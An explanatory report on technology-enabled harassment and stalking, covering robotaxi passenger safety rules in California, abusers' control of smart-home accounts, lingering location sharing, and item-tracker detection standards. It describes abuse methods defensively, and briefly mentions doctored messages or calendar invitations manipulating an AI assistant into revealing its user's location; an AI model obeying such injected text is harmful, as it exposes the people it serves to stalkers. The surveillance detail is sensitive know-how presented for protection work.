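When another car is following, driving somewhere safer is a better response. Stephanie's robotaxi took her home with the young men behind it, which could have shown them where she lived. A passenger can already change her destination to a police station, but she has to think of it and know that it's open late at night. Waymo could keep a list of staffed places with their opening hours and let her choose the nearest one with a single button. The car would follow traffic rules and wouldn't drive close to anyone, so this would add hardly any risk to bystanders. Of the changes a company could make soon, this one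 has the most benefit relative to its danger, although it can't help a passenger whose car is blocked.

A direct link to emergency dispatchers would fix another problem from the same chase. The dispatcher told Stephanie that the police could not send a car to a moving vehicle, but Waymo always knows where its cars are and where they are going. If the company sent that information to the dispatcher, officers could wait for the car along its route. Staff would have to check alarms first, because dispatchers would soon start ignoring them if they received 450 a week and only four were real. Even with the link, the police may arrive too late for an attack that lasts five minutes.

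Passengers often ask for more control. Choosing the destination, locking the doors and sounding the horn put nobody in danger, so there is little reason to withhold these controls. A button that makes the car drive on regardless of what is in front of it could be dangerous. The passenger may be in the back seat, unable to see a child in front of the bonnet. She may be drunk, which is a common reason to take a taxi, or wrong about the man outside. Koopman has pointed out that passengers can't order these cars to break traffic rules, and that restriction seems right here.

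Even a harmless control like the horn can fall short. Waymo listed rider-operated honking among its new features in January 2026, but Sherman Watson still couldn't sound the horn when vandals attacked his car that May. The feature may not have reached his car, or the prompt may never have appeared. The plan's accessibility section presents the horn as a way for passengers to find a car waiting at the pickup point, and the app limits how often they can use it. Waymo also offers it as a way to respond to danger, but only in Part VI.

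### California's rules for passenger safety

Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. Harassment of passengers is mostly the CPUC's responsibility.

Under a 2020 CPUC decision, a company that wants to charge for driverless rides must write a Passenger Safety Plan. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the letter approving Waymo's latest plan, lists what such a plan must cover. The company has to explain how it will respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the car, "such as hostile individuals". It must also let passengers contact it during the ride and give them a "timely and complete response". A separate duty to describe how it prevents assault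 and harassment applies only to companies that offer shared rides, so a passenger threatened from the street has to rely on the requirement about hostile individuals.

The commission's staff approved Waymo's plan on 14 August 2026, more than six months after the company filed it. They found it "complete relative to the requirements", meaning that it covered every required topic. For a revised plan like this one, the rules allow staff to decide only whether the request fits what the commission has already authorised. A company can pass without showing that its methods work, and the requirements don't specify how many seconds count as timely.

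No one challenged this part of the plan either. The commission received 29 letters of support, mostly about road safety, access for disabled people and the economy. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee protested over blocked trolley tracks, lost taxi jobs and local control. Waymo replied that neither had questioned whether its safety plan was adequate, and staff rejected both protests as outside the scope of the review. In May, staff asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and major disruptions to the service.

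The approval letter describes the rider-operated horn as a way for passengers to "find their way to their vehicle". It does not mention using the horn against a threat, which Waymo describes in Part VI. The omission may only be the result of summarizing, but it fits the impression that nobody reviewed the plan with a trapped passenger in mind.

### What companies must report

California requires robotaxi companies to report harassment. Before November 2024, they reported quarterly totals that included assaults and harassment along with collisions and traffic citations. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (D.24-11-002, 2024) replaced the totals with a record of each incident. Each record must give the time, place and vehicle, and state whether anyone claimed harassment or assault and of what type. The commission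 wanted to see patterns by location and time of day, which totals can't show.

Companies report harassment claims and every trip to the commission, so it should have the figures needed to assess Waymo's statement that such incidents are "extremely rare". In a hypothetical quarter with 40 harassment claims and 4 million trips, the rate would be one claim per 100,000 trips. The commission publishes quarterly data on its website, but companies can ask it to keep some of their data confidential.

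Such a rate would count claims, so it would still miss passengers like Madelline, who never contacted Waymo. It would also mix two very different problems if the form's "types" of harassment don't separate strangers outside the car from fellow passengers inside it. Smaller test services have to send detailed reports only once they exceed 300 passenger trips in a quarter.

The same decision created a second kind of report, for "stoppage events", in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Companies must describe each one that lasts two minutes or more during passenger service, and must include stops of 30 seconds or more in fleet-wide figures. San Francisco had wanted a report every time a car asked for remote assistance, while Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only cars that someone had to retrieve in person. Their proposal would have left out a case like Amina V.'s, because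 her car drove on after support stepped in.

It isn't clear whether a car blocked by a pedestrian counts as an event under CPUC's definition. CPUC excludes routine stops, and one of its examples is yielding to another road user. Read literally, that excludes a car blocked for six minutes, since it is yielding the whole time. But the commission also says that an event begins when the car first stops, even if that stop was routine, and that help from "other individuals" can count as outside assistance. A car like Amina V.'s, which stayed put after the men had moved, fits the definition well if it was stuck for two minutes. A car that drives off once the attacker leaves probably doesn't. The commission could settle this in one sentence, which would make the data much more useful to anyone studying threats to passengers.

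### Rules still in motion

The DMV adopted its own regulations on 28 April 2026. Most of the attention went to heavy driverless lorries, which the state had banned, but Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) notes that the regulations also expand safety and oversight requirements for every class of self-driving vehicle. Some provisions took effect at once, with others due over the following months, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* (2026). The regulations include rules on how companies answer first responders, which should help an officer deal with a stopped car, though a passenger still has to get the officer there.

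The utilities commission is rewriting its robotaxi rules in proceeding R.25-08-013, opened in August 2025. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft by Commissioner Matthew Baker dated 4 September 2026, covers exemptions from general taxi rules, suspended permits, public maps of where cars may operate, airports, and vehicles built without driver controls. It does not address harassment from outside the car. The closest provision would require companies serving airports to describe the particular risks to passengers there in their safety plans.

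The draft had no legal force until the commissioners voted, which they could do on 8 October at the earliest. On 30 October, KQED still described the rules as in the process of adoption. On 8 December, Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, reported that the commission had voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi service at airports, so it has probably adopted the airport part of the draft, and perhaps all of it. The final text may differ from the September draft, which required written approval from staff, because Hale describes the commission as dropping its own approval step for airport rides.

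Much of the public argument has been about who should make these rules. Uber and Lyft drivers and public employees rallied outside the commission's meeting on 29 October to demand more say for cities. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials made the same case in November, after a ban on Waymo on California freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. The commission has so far refused to give cities a veto, arguing that it would create a patchwork of local regulations. Local control might help threatened passengers if a city used it to demand faster links to its own dispatchers, but the protesters have mostly talked about jobs, traffic and public transport.

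The commission has postponed its decision on rules for children travelling alone. Waymo currently requires an adult account holder to ride with anyone under 18 in California. If the commission relaxes that rule, a 14-year-old could have to find the support button while a stranger bangs on the window.

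## How smart-home accounts let one person control another

A robotaxi passenger usually holds the account for her own ride, but a person can live for years with a lock, heating and cameras controlled through someone else's login. The companies that sell these devices treat whoever has that login as the person in charge, even after he has moved out.

### How a connected home assigns power

The person who sets up a smart device installs the app, creates an account and links the device to it, which makes them the account owner. The owner can invite other people as members or guests, usually with fewer powers. Any cameras also film people in the home who have no account, such as a child, a lodger or a visiting grandmother.

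*Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) sets out what each role can do on a hypothetical smart lock, loosely based on a real one made by the company August.

| Power | Owner | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and unlock the door | Yes | Yes |
| Read the activity log | Yes | No |
| Invite new owners or guests | Yes | No |
| Remove owners or guests | Yes | No |

This lock's log records who locked or unlocked the door and when. An owner can use it to track when a guest comes and goes, but the guest can't look up her own record. Making both partners owners doesn't fully solve this, because the main owner can still remove the other owners.

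The account owner can usually control devices from anywhere, because his phone sends commands through the company's servers. He can watch the cameras live or play back recordings. He can also write automations, which are rules that run by themselves, such as switching the heating off at ten or messaging him whenever the front door opens. These keep running after he has left.

Putting one person in charge of the account is sensible because somebody has to be able to remove a former babysitter's access or stop a ten-year-old from unlocking the door, and in most homes nobody minds who does it. But *Still unsafe*, a 2026 paper on women's online safety, points out that this design assumes a "harmonious household".

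The owner is also more likely to be a man. Slupska and Tanczer cite research showing that men more often set up and maintain smart-home technology. For *‘I Feel Like We’re Really Behind the Game’*, Tanczer, Parkin and López-Neira interviewed 34 people in UK support services and the police. Some said that abusers commonly set up their partners' phones and laptops. Some abusers gave devices as presents early in the relationship and later used them for monitoring. Leonie Tanczer, who leads this research at University College London (UCL), says in ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims* that the partner may never have wanted the device.

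### When one partner moves out

In an invented example, Tom bought a doorbell camera, a hall camera, a thermostat, a smart speaker and a smart lock for the home he shared with his partner, Nadia, and set them all up on his own account. Nadia is a guest on the lock and a member on everything else. When they separate, Tom hands back his keys and moves out. Nadia is now the user, because she lives there, and Tom is a third party, but the devices are still on his account and her access to them hasn't changed.

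| What Tom can still do | What Nadia can find out |
|---|---|
| See in the lock's log when she leaves and returns | Nothing, because guests can't open the log |
| Watch the hall camera live | That someone is watching, if the camera has a light and she sees it |
| Turn the heating off at night | That the flat is cold and the setting has changed |
| Unlock the front door | That the door is unlocked |
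| Remove her from the account | That her app has stopped working |

Only the last of these would clearly show her that somebody had acted against her. The camera may leave her no evidence. Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2024), in *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, found that one home hub showed a light and a notice during live viewing but kept no record afterwards. If Tom watches through a hub like that while Nadia is asleep, she can't find out in the morning.

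A victim can easily mistake a cold flat or an unlocked door for a device fault, or for her own forgetfulness. Abusers exploit this to gaslight her, which means making her doubt her memory or sanity. Bowles's *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* describes early calls to helplines and shelters from women who felt they were going crazy. One woman's air conditioner switched itself off, another's door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Each of them could have checked a log with names and times to see whether a person was responsible, but only if her role on the account allowed her to read it.

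Nadia may be able to check one record, the history of voice commands. On a hub that Brown and colleagues tested, every user could play back everybody's commands by default. But Tom now controls the flat from his phone and has no reason to talk to the speaker, so the recent recordings would mostly be of Nadia, and Tom could listen to them too.

If Nadia had set everything up, she could remove Tom herself, but he might not lose access right away. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020), whose title refers to intimate partner violence, cites tests of 19 popular devices. 16 of them had trouble cutting off former users, even after a password change or an explicit removal. This can happen when an app stays signed in with a token, a string of characters that the company's server accepts in place of the password. If a new password doesn't cancel the old tokens, Tom's phone can still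 control the devices. Those tests are at least six years old, and companies may since have fixed some of the devices.

She would also have to find every connection. eSafety warns that shared IDs, family accounts and secondary profiles can each leave someone else in control, and that it is easy to miss one. In its May 2026 paper, the regulator adds that many devices have no easy-to-find list of the people and devices with access, and don't show which other products they share data with. It also cites research finding that the web pages used to control such devices often gave users no alert when somebody tried to log in.

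### How common this is

Charities and researchers have good evidence that smart-home abuse happens, but much weaker evidence of how often. Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, recorded 967 referrals to its technology team between April 2025 and March 2026, up 78% from 542 the year before. These figures don't measure smart-home abuse, because the team also handles economic abuse, such as a partner forcing someone into debt, which 414 of the 967 people reported. Referrals without reported economic abuse still rose by about 61%, from 344 to 553, so abuse through technology probably accounts for much of the growth.

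More referrals can also mean that more people have heard of the service. Refuge's *Leading the way* explains that the team takes only the most complex cases, so its numbers leave out many survivors and can't be used to calculate a rate for the population. The team's training lead writes in Brodie's *Lessons from the Frontline* that disclosures of hidden surveillance and smart-device misuse "continu[e] to grow", but she doesn't give a count. She reports that 56% of the team's referrals in 2025 were high risk.

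The Mayor of London's *Tech-enabled violence against women and girls is a global emergency* (2026) summarises UCL researchers' analysis of 1,525 earlier referrals to Refuge, from April 2019 to September 2023. Monitoring or control appeared in 49% of them. In the largest group of survivors, about 54% of the abuse involved phones, calls or messages, and under 4% involved security devices. Support workers interviewed by Tanczer and colleagues between 2018 and 2020 likewise said they rarely came across smart-device abuse, but they mostly expected it to increase. Both sets of evidence predate Refuge's recent rise, so the share of abuse involving such devices may be higher now.

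News reports often give a much larger number. Landes writes in *How Abusers Are Weaponizing Smart Speakers, Glasses, Doorbell Cameras & More* that technology features in 99.3% of gender-based violence cases, and the article's subtitle says these cases involve smart devices. SBS News, part of an Australian public broadcaster, reported that more than 99% of domestic violence victims had experienced technology-facilitated abuse.

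The 99.3% comes from a 2020 survey by Woodlock, Bentley and colleagues. *Second National Survey on Technology Abuse and Domestic Violence in Australia* asked 442 frontline workers whether they had ever had clients who had been "abused, stalked or threatened via technology". Of these, 439 said yes, one said no and two weren't sure. The figure is the share of workers who had ever had such a client, and a worker could say yes because of one client who had received threatening texts.

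A figure like this can be very high even when the abuse is uncommon. If only one client in ten had experienced it, a worker who had seen 47 unrelated clients would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁷) of having met at least one who had.

Woodlock and colleagues stress in their report that the number describes the people who took the survey, but experts have misread it too. Brown and colleagues write that 99.3% of Australian frontline workers "regularly assist" such clients, but the workers weren't asked that. An older eSafety post, *When "smart" is not necessarily safe*, cites a survey of support workers and says that 98% of cases involved online abuse. The survey it cites was probably the 2015 version of the same survey, in which 98.3% of workers said yes.

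The 2020 survey also asked workers how often they saw abusers use each kind of technology, a lesser-known question that is more useful here.

| How often workers saw it | Smart-home technology | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| All the time | 2.1% | 60.7% |
| Often | 14.7% | 36.5% |
| Sometimes | 26.0% | 2.3% |
| Rarely | 41.0% | 0.2% |
| Never | 16.1% | 0.2% |

Most of the workers surveyed had seen smart-home abuse at least once, but few saw it regularly. They answered from memory during the first months of the pandemic, and most were recruited through a network of specialist women's services. Still, their answers match what Tanczer and colleagues heard in the UK, where one interviewee described technology abuse as "very phone-based".

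All of these sources probably undercount the abuse, because support workers can record only what clients have noticed. According to Brodie, survivors often feel "paranoid" or "uneasy" at home without being able to say how the abuser is using the technology. Janickyj, Koukopoulos and colleagues (2025) say in *What is tech abuse and how can we tackle it?* that the lack of an agreed definition also makes it harder to measure how widespread the abuse is.

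### What AI adds

Tom can already see everything the cameras at Nadia's flat record, but an assistant that can describe footage would let him monitor her in much less time. If the cameras record 30 clips a day, each 20 seconds long, he would need about five hours a month to watch them all. With the assistant, he could ask who came to the door on Tuesday night and get an answer in seconds.

An assistant can reveal more about who was home than any one device, because it could combine the lock's log with data from motion sensors, the thermostat and voice commands. Even if Nadia covered the hall camera, the other devices might show that two people had come in at eleven. An assistant could refuse to answer questions about who was home, but it might then also refuse a parent at work who asks nearly the same thing to check that a child has got home from school.

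Face recognition can identify each visitor, so Tom could learn that Nadia has a new partner and how often he stays. Voice recognition could identify people who never pass a camera. Mistakes are also dangerous, because a jealous man may not consider that the assistant could be wrong. Software that names the wrong person in one clip in 100 will make about nine mistakes in a month of 900 clips.

AI also makes automations easier to create. Tom once had to work through several menus to get a message whenever the front door opened after midnight. An assistant that takes plain requests could set this up from one sentence. This helps abusers with no technical skill, known as UI-bound adversaries.

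If an assistant told each person only what they could already look up, a guest couldn't use it to get around her limits. But this wouldn't protect Nadia, because Tom is the owner and can look up everything. To protect her, a company would have to change the account roles first, or have the assistant treat questions about another adult's movements differently from questions about the heating.

The same functions could help Nadia if her role allowed it. Slupska and Tanczer cite research showing that survivors under stress find it harder to focus on the details of screens and menus. She might find it much easier to ask who turned off the heating last night than to search five apps.

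This argument so far rests mostly on what the functions can do, because the published cases rarely involve them. eSafety says that AI in toys, televisions and home assistants brings additional risks, but its examples are doctored calendar invitations and a chatbot's advice on stalking, not a former partner questioning the assistant in someone's home. Brown and colleagues tested a Google hub and an Amazon hub in early 2020, before assistants could hold this kind of conversation about a home, so their results don't show what an owner or a former member can ask today.

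### Fixes that an abuser can use too

Slupska and Tanczer suggest 19 changes to their smart lock and its accounts, but accept that an abuser could misuse some of them. Brown and colleagues think some fixes of this kind would take only minor coding, though others would cost more, especially on devices people already own.

An easy first step is to show a list of everyone who has access. Nadia would see Tom's name on the speaker's screen and know that he was still connected. The list has to show phones and computers as well as people, because if Tom signed in with her password, a list of people would show only her. But Tom can read the list too. If Nadia signs in from a women's shelter, a precise location could lead him there, so Slupska and Tanczer want login records to stay vague. A vague record is less useful to Nadia, though, because "a phone in London" could be his or hers.

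Devices could also notify everyone at home, with a light or a sound, when somebody watches a camera or changes a setting. This would reach people who have no account. Slupska and Tanczer would also tell the other account holders whenever someone checks the access log, which might embarrass a person who checks it twenty times a day. But people in a busy family would soon ignore so many notices. Notices also wouldn't deter an abuser who wants the victim to know about the surveillance. A worker in the Australian survey described a woman who felt unable to leave after a man told her he had the property under video surveillance.

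Equal roles for adults would stop one partner from reading a log that the other can't. Deciding who can remove whom is harder. If either adult can remove the other, whoever acts first keeps control of the account, and Tom could lock Nadia out on the night of an argument. If both have to agree, as Slupska and Tanczer suggest for major changes, Tom can stay connected indefinitely by refusing.

The company could settle the dispute, but it would have to judge between two people who may each accuse the other of abuse. Slupska and Tanczer say that companies have neither the experience nor the authority for this, and that they should be reluctant to remove an owner. An impostor might also use a procedure for removing owners to take over a stranger's home. Slupska and Tanczer still want companies to prepare for such cases, for example by acting on a court order. Equal roles help couples who get along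 but don't solve the problem of a separation.

A local override is a control inside the home that takes priority over the app, such as a dial on the thermostat, a shutter on the camera or a switch that turns off remote access. It avoids much of this argument because Nadia could keep the flat warm and the camera shut without removing Tom from the account or proving that she owns anything.

The override helps whoever is in the home, who is usually but not always the right person. If Nadia had fled and Tom had stayed, he could shut off a camera she had installed because she was afraid of him. While they still live together, he can forbid her to touch the switch. Tanczer similarly warns in ITPro that an abuser may deliberately keep someone from using a device's privacy features. Even so, being in the room is better evidence of who the user is than having bought the thermostat. For heating, lights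 and indoor cameras, an override probably gives the most protection for the least risk. Locks need more care, since the person inside could be a burglar.

A full reset would remove all former members and let the resident start again. Slupska and Tanczer want it to be simple, perhaps a single button, but difficult to trigger from outside the home's Wi-Fi network. It would also have to cancel every old token, or Tom's phone might still have access. But an abuser who lives in the home could press the same button and make himself the new owner. A thief could also reset a stolen camera, which gives companies a reason to keep devices tied to their first account. A reset might also delete the logs that Nadia needs to prove what happened.

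### Why cutting him off can be dangerous

Slupska and Tanczer propose that the device send a final "good-bye" message to all its users after a reset, so that nobody could reset it secretly. The message would protect Nadia if Tom reset the lock, but it would also alert him immediately if she did. He would probably find out anyway when his app stopped showing the flat.

An abusive partner who is removed from a smart-home account may turn up at the victim's door, so the usual security practice of removing an intruder as quickly as possible can be dangerous. He used the access to control her, and when he loses it, he learns that she has found out or is leaving. Slupska and Tanczer warn that removing an abuser's account can lead him to confront or harm the victim, even when she is the rightful owner. In *When convenience becomes control*, the support charity SARSAS gives the same warning about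 changing passwords or settings, and advises people to make a safety plan first with a trusted friend, a support worker or a helpline.

An alert meant to help her can cause the same problem. David Emms of the security company Kaspersky told ITPro that if she deletes stalkerware after being warned about it, the person who installed it will get a notification, which puts her in danger. He suggests that anyone who thinks she is being abused should get advice before doing anything about the phone. Woodlock and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis of earlier studies in which stalking was associated with 2.79 times the risk of homicide by a partner. That is a good reason to plan for how he might react, though it doesn't show that cutting off access causes killings.

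Companies could make the planning easier. An app could let Nadia check who has access without notifying the others and, before she removes someone, show her what that person will see. It could also let her remove Tom silently or at a time she chooses. But Tom could also silently remove her, and she might not find out until the front door wouldn't open.

Waiting is also risky. If a woman leaves the cameras connected to avoid provoking her partner, he may see her packing to leave.

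## How shared locations, item trackers and connected cars are used to follow people

After a woman moves out of a home full of her partner's cameras, he may still be able to track her through her phone, her car or an item tracker in her bag. Someone who can see a person's location on a map can follow her from another city, whereas the young men who chased Stephanie's robotaxi had to keep up with it.

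He can get that view in three main ways. She may have agreed to share her phone's location and never turned it off. He may have hidden a tracker in her belongings. Or she may drive a car whose app account is still in his name.

| Route | Who sees her position | What she learns | Where protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared location | Anyone she once allowed | Usually nothing when he looks | Sharing continues until she remembers it, and he can see when she stops |
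| Item tracker | The tag's owner | Her phone may warn her, often hours later | He may know her address before the warning comes |
| Connected car | Whoever controls the car's app account | Often nothing | The company may refuse to remove him |

Stalking by partners is common, with or without these tools. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites a US government survey from 2016 and 2017, which found that an intimate partner had stalked 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men. Nobody has comparable figures for shared locations, item trackers and connected cars separately. In the German survey of counsellors, Bluetooth trackers came up far less often than access to accounts and phones. A partner with that access can also turn on location sharing.

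### Sharing that outlasts consent

Phones let people share their live location with friends and family, often for an hour, a day or indefinitely. Suppose Nadia, from the earlier smart-home example, turned this on at a festival so Tom could find her in the crowd. Two years later they separate and she moves, but Tom can still see her new address on the map. The app's settings still give him permission, so the app may not warn her when he looks.

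Consent can be doubtful from the start, too. A partner may demand location sharing as proof of trust, or switch it on while he has her phone. eSafety cites research in which young people were more likely than others to excuse location tracking as a sign of love. Levy and Schneier note that people easily repurpose child-tracking and employee-tracking apps to follow partners. They also cite signs that some developers know about this and condone it.

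Little of this involves AI, although researchers have shown that a doctored message can make an assistant give away its user's location. Ordinary sharing needs simpler fixes, most obviously an expiry date. If sharing ended after 30 days unless Nadia renewed it, and she stopped wanting it at a random point in that period, Tom could follow her for another 15 days on average instead of two years. Automatic expiry also gives her an excuse, because she can say the app ended the sharing.

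Monthly expiry would burden people who want to keep sharing their location. In a family of five where everyone shares with everyone else, there are 20 permissions, so the family would have to renew 240 times a year. Most people would soon approve renewals without reading them. A controlling partner can also insist each month that the other person renew.

Periodic reminders are less of a nuisance. A monthly notice could remind Nadia that Tom can still see her location, and it would be more useful if it included when he last looked. But a partner who regularly checks her phone might see the notice and ask what she plans to do about it, so she should be able to choose where it appears.

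It is hard for Nadia to stop sharing her location without Tom noticing. Even if the app sends him no message, he will see that she has disappeared from his map. The app could show him the same "location unavailable" screen that he would see if her battery had died. That might give her a night to get somewhere safe, but he won't believe that her battery has been dead for a week. Showing him her last position as if it were current would work for longer, but doing the same to a parent could send them to the wrong place to look for a missing teenager. For sharing between adults, the ambiguous screen seems the better choice.

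### How strangers' phones find a tag

An **item tracker** is a small tag that reports its position through nearby phones. People put them on keys and suitcases, and the best-known ones are Apple's AirTag, Samsung's SmartTag and Tile. Most of these tags can't determine their own position. Instead, a tag sends out a short Bluetooth signal containing an identifier, every few seconds or more often. When a phone on the right network passes by, it picks up the signal, adds its own position and sends both to the company, without the phone's owner noticing. The tag's owner can then see the tag on a map.

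*A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (Jang, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) explains that iPhones and iPads report the positions of nearby AirTags without asking the device's owner to opt in, while Samsung and Tile users have to agree first. A woman's iPhone may therefore be reporting the position of an AirTag that someone has hidden in her bag.

How closely a tag can track someone depends mostly on how many compatible phones are nearby. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) found that AirTags and SmartTags could reveal half of a victim's movements to within 10 metres, with a one-hour delay. Following someone live was less practical, because locating a tag to within 100 metres usually took at least ten minutes. The measurements date from the pandemic, when fewer people were out.

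Jang and colleagues later gave tags to 22 volunteers travelling in 29 countries and also tested them in a campus cafeteria. At busy times, with more than 300 Apple devices nearby, an AirTag's position updated over 45 times an hour on average, or about once every 80 seconds. The earlier study had found 10 to 15 updates an hour however many devices were nearby. Live tracking may now be practical in a crowd, though the location of a tag on an empty country road could go unreported for a long time.

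### Why the identifier keeps changing

If the tag on a woman's keys always sent the same identifier, anyone with a few Bluetooth receivers could use it to recognise her. A shopping centre could log her visits, and so could a stalker, without planting a tracker on her. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of Apple and Google's joint specification, therefore requires a tag near its owner to change its identifier every 15 minutes.

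Changing identifiers this often would also make a hidden tag almost impossible to detect. Nadia's phone would pick up 96 different identifiers in a day, with no way to link them to a single tag in her coat. So under the specification, a tag that has been away from its owner for more than 30 minutes switches to "separated" mode and keeps each identifier for 24 hours. It also marks its signal to show that its owner is elsewhere.

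Changing a tag's identifier less often leaves some innocent people exposed. If Nadia borrows her sister's keys, someone with receivers could recognise their tag all day. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026) points to a possible solution using secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that are useless until someone has collected enough of them. A tag could change its identifier often but include a small piece of a lasting secret in each signal. A phone that spent hours with the tag would collect enough pieces to recognise it, while a receiver in a shop doorway would not. In one design, though, the pieces needed so much space that the tag had to send two Bluetooth packets instead of one.

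### How a phone decides that a tag is following someone

A phone regularly scans for tags in separated mode and ignores the ones its user owns. When an unknown tag keeps turning up, the phone has to distinguish a planted tag from the many harmless ones that behave in the same way. The phone's user may have borrowed a coat with a tag in its pocket, or be sitting near a suitcase whose owner is in another carriage. Even a tag in its owner's pocket can appear separated if he has turned off Bluetooth on his phone.

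The simplest rule is to warn people after a tag has been near them for a set time. In the invented example below, a city has a million phones, and 20 people a day are carrying a tag that somebody planted on them. The phones detect all 20, but the number of false alarms depends on how long they wait before warning someone.

| Warn after | False alarms a day | How often each phone raises one | Share of warnings that are real |
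|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50,000 | Every 20 days | About 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 hour | 5,000 | Every 200 days | About 1 in 250 |
| 4 hours | 500 | Every five or six years | 1 in 26 |

If Nadia's journey home takes 40 minutes, only the 15-minute rule warns her before Tom can learn her address. But that rule would also give her about 18 false alarms a year, and she would probably be ignoring alerts by the time a real one came. Ledvina and colleagues give the same reason for caution, and add that false alerts frighten people and lead them to seek help they don't need.

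Phones can detect unwanted trackers more accurately by considering places as well as time. A tag in a fellow passenger's suitcase may stay near Nadia for three hours, but it won't then go with her to the supermarket. *AirGuard* (2022) describes an Android app for detecting Apple's tags. According to Jang and colleagues, the app flagged an AirTag after detecting it in three separate places within 24 hours. This greatly reduces false alarms, but by the time the app alerts the victim, the tag has often already been to their home.

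Delano and colleagues propose a confidence score that rises with the time a tag spends nearby, how closely its movements match the user's, and how many places it appears in. A low score would trigger a quiet notice, and a high one an urgent warning. They also suggest letting users choose the sensitivity, as AirGuard does. That would suit a woman who has just left a violent partner, since she would probably accept a false alarm every few weeks to get a quicker warning. It won't help people who don't suspect that anyone would want to follow them, because they will leave the setting alone.

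### The 2024 specification and what came after

For several years, protection from unwanted tracking depended on the kind of phone a person had. iPhones warned their users about unknown AirTags, but Android users had to scan for them with a separate app until Google added automatic warnings in August 2023. On 13 May 2024, Google (2024) announced that it and Apple now supported alerts on both systems. According to the companies' statement, the alerts work on phones running iOS 17.5 or Android 6.0 and later (MacDailyNews, *Apple and Google deliver support for unwanted tracking alerts*, 2024). These phones show an "[Item] Found Moving With You" alert, whichever system the tag belongs to.

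The specification also requires every tag to make a sound when someone who has received an alert requests it through her phone, so that she can find the tag. Tags with a motion detector must also make a noise on their own if they are moved after a long time away from their owners. Tom's Guide's *AirTag anti-stalking measures tested* reports that Apple first set this delay at three days, to balance warnings against nuisance noise. The specification now requires a random delay of between 8 and 24 hours. Counting the half hour before separated mode begins, a tag slipped into a coat at 8 p.m. could start making noise any time between 4:30 the next morning and 8:30 the next evening.

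The alerts work only if manufacturers follow the specification, and some sell trackers for the use it is meant to prevent. eSafety describes sellers on TikTok Shop in 2025 who promoted GPS trackers for secretly following a romantic partner and advertised their lack of safety features. Shop figures showed more than 100,000 sales. A phone can't give an alert about a tracker that doesn't send the agreed Bluetooth signal.

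The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group to turn the companies' work into a shared standard, but progress has been slow. IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, the group's list of documents, shows that its drafts on how tags should behave and how networks should find them had both expired by spring 2026. Only Delano and colleagues' threat model, which they updated in August, was still active. Ledvina and colleagues revised the companies' own specification in June, but it remains a draft.

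Delano and colleagues want tag networks to go beyond what the companies now require and keep a log of who looked up a tag's location and when, which owners couldn't easily delete. The log would help a woman whose ex follows her through her own tag, because her phone recognises the tag as hers and shows no alert. They also want companies to use fixed wording for the message that a lost tag displays, so that nobody can use it to send threats.

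Delano and colleagues object most strongly to Tile's anti-theft mode, which hides a tag from Tile's own scanning feature so that a thief can't find it. Tile asks users of this mode for identification and a selfie. They reply that this helps a victim only if she finds the tag, which the mode is designed to prevent. Bike owners have a legitimate complaint, since an alert prompts a thief to look for the tag. But a stolen bike is easier to replace than a secret address, so protecting people from stalking should come first.

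### How well the alerts work

The best test of these alerts comes from the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German security research institute. In *Will our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz (2024) gave an AirTag to each of 50 colleagues, half with iPhones and half with Android phones, who all knew about the test. The researchers first checked that the phones' settings allowed an alert. The colleagues then carried the tag for two days or until their phone warned them.

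| | iPhones | Android phones |
|---|---|---|
| Phones tested | 25 | 25 |
| Gave a warning | 25 | 14 |
| Median time to warning | 4 hours | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Average time to warning | 4 hours 58 minutes | 11 hours 51 minutes |

The Android times leave out the 11 phones that never gave a warning, so they make Android look faster than it was. With only 25 phones in each group, the true share of Android phones that give a warning could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 73%. Even though all 25 iPhones gave one, as many as one in ten could plausibly fail to. The gap between the two groups is still too large to attribute to chance. It may have narrowed since, because the phones ran software from late 2023, before the joint alerts of May 2024.

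Most of the warnings came after people had arrived home. *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025) explains that this timing is deliberate, because it reduces false alarms from tags that people pass every day. It also lets a stalker learn where someone lives before she knows about the tag. Trackers could reveal half of a person's movements with an hour's delay, so a median wait of four hours for a warning gives him plenty of time.

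These were good conditions for an alert. Many participants had turned off Bluetooth, location services or notifications for unrelated reasons, and would have missed their alerts if the researchers hadn't checked their settings. The participants also worked at a security institute, so they were probably better than most people at keeping their phones up to date.

An alert is useful only if people understand it. For a second study, *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues gave 19 people a disguised AirTag and told them the study was about activity tracking. Most got an alert within a day, but many ignored it. The alert said that the tag's owner could see its location but didn't mention stalking. One person switched off their phone, which doesn't stop the tracking because other people's phones can still report the tag's location.

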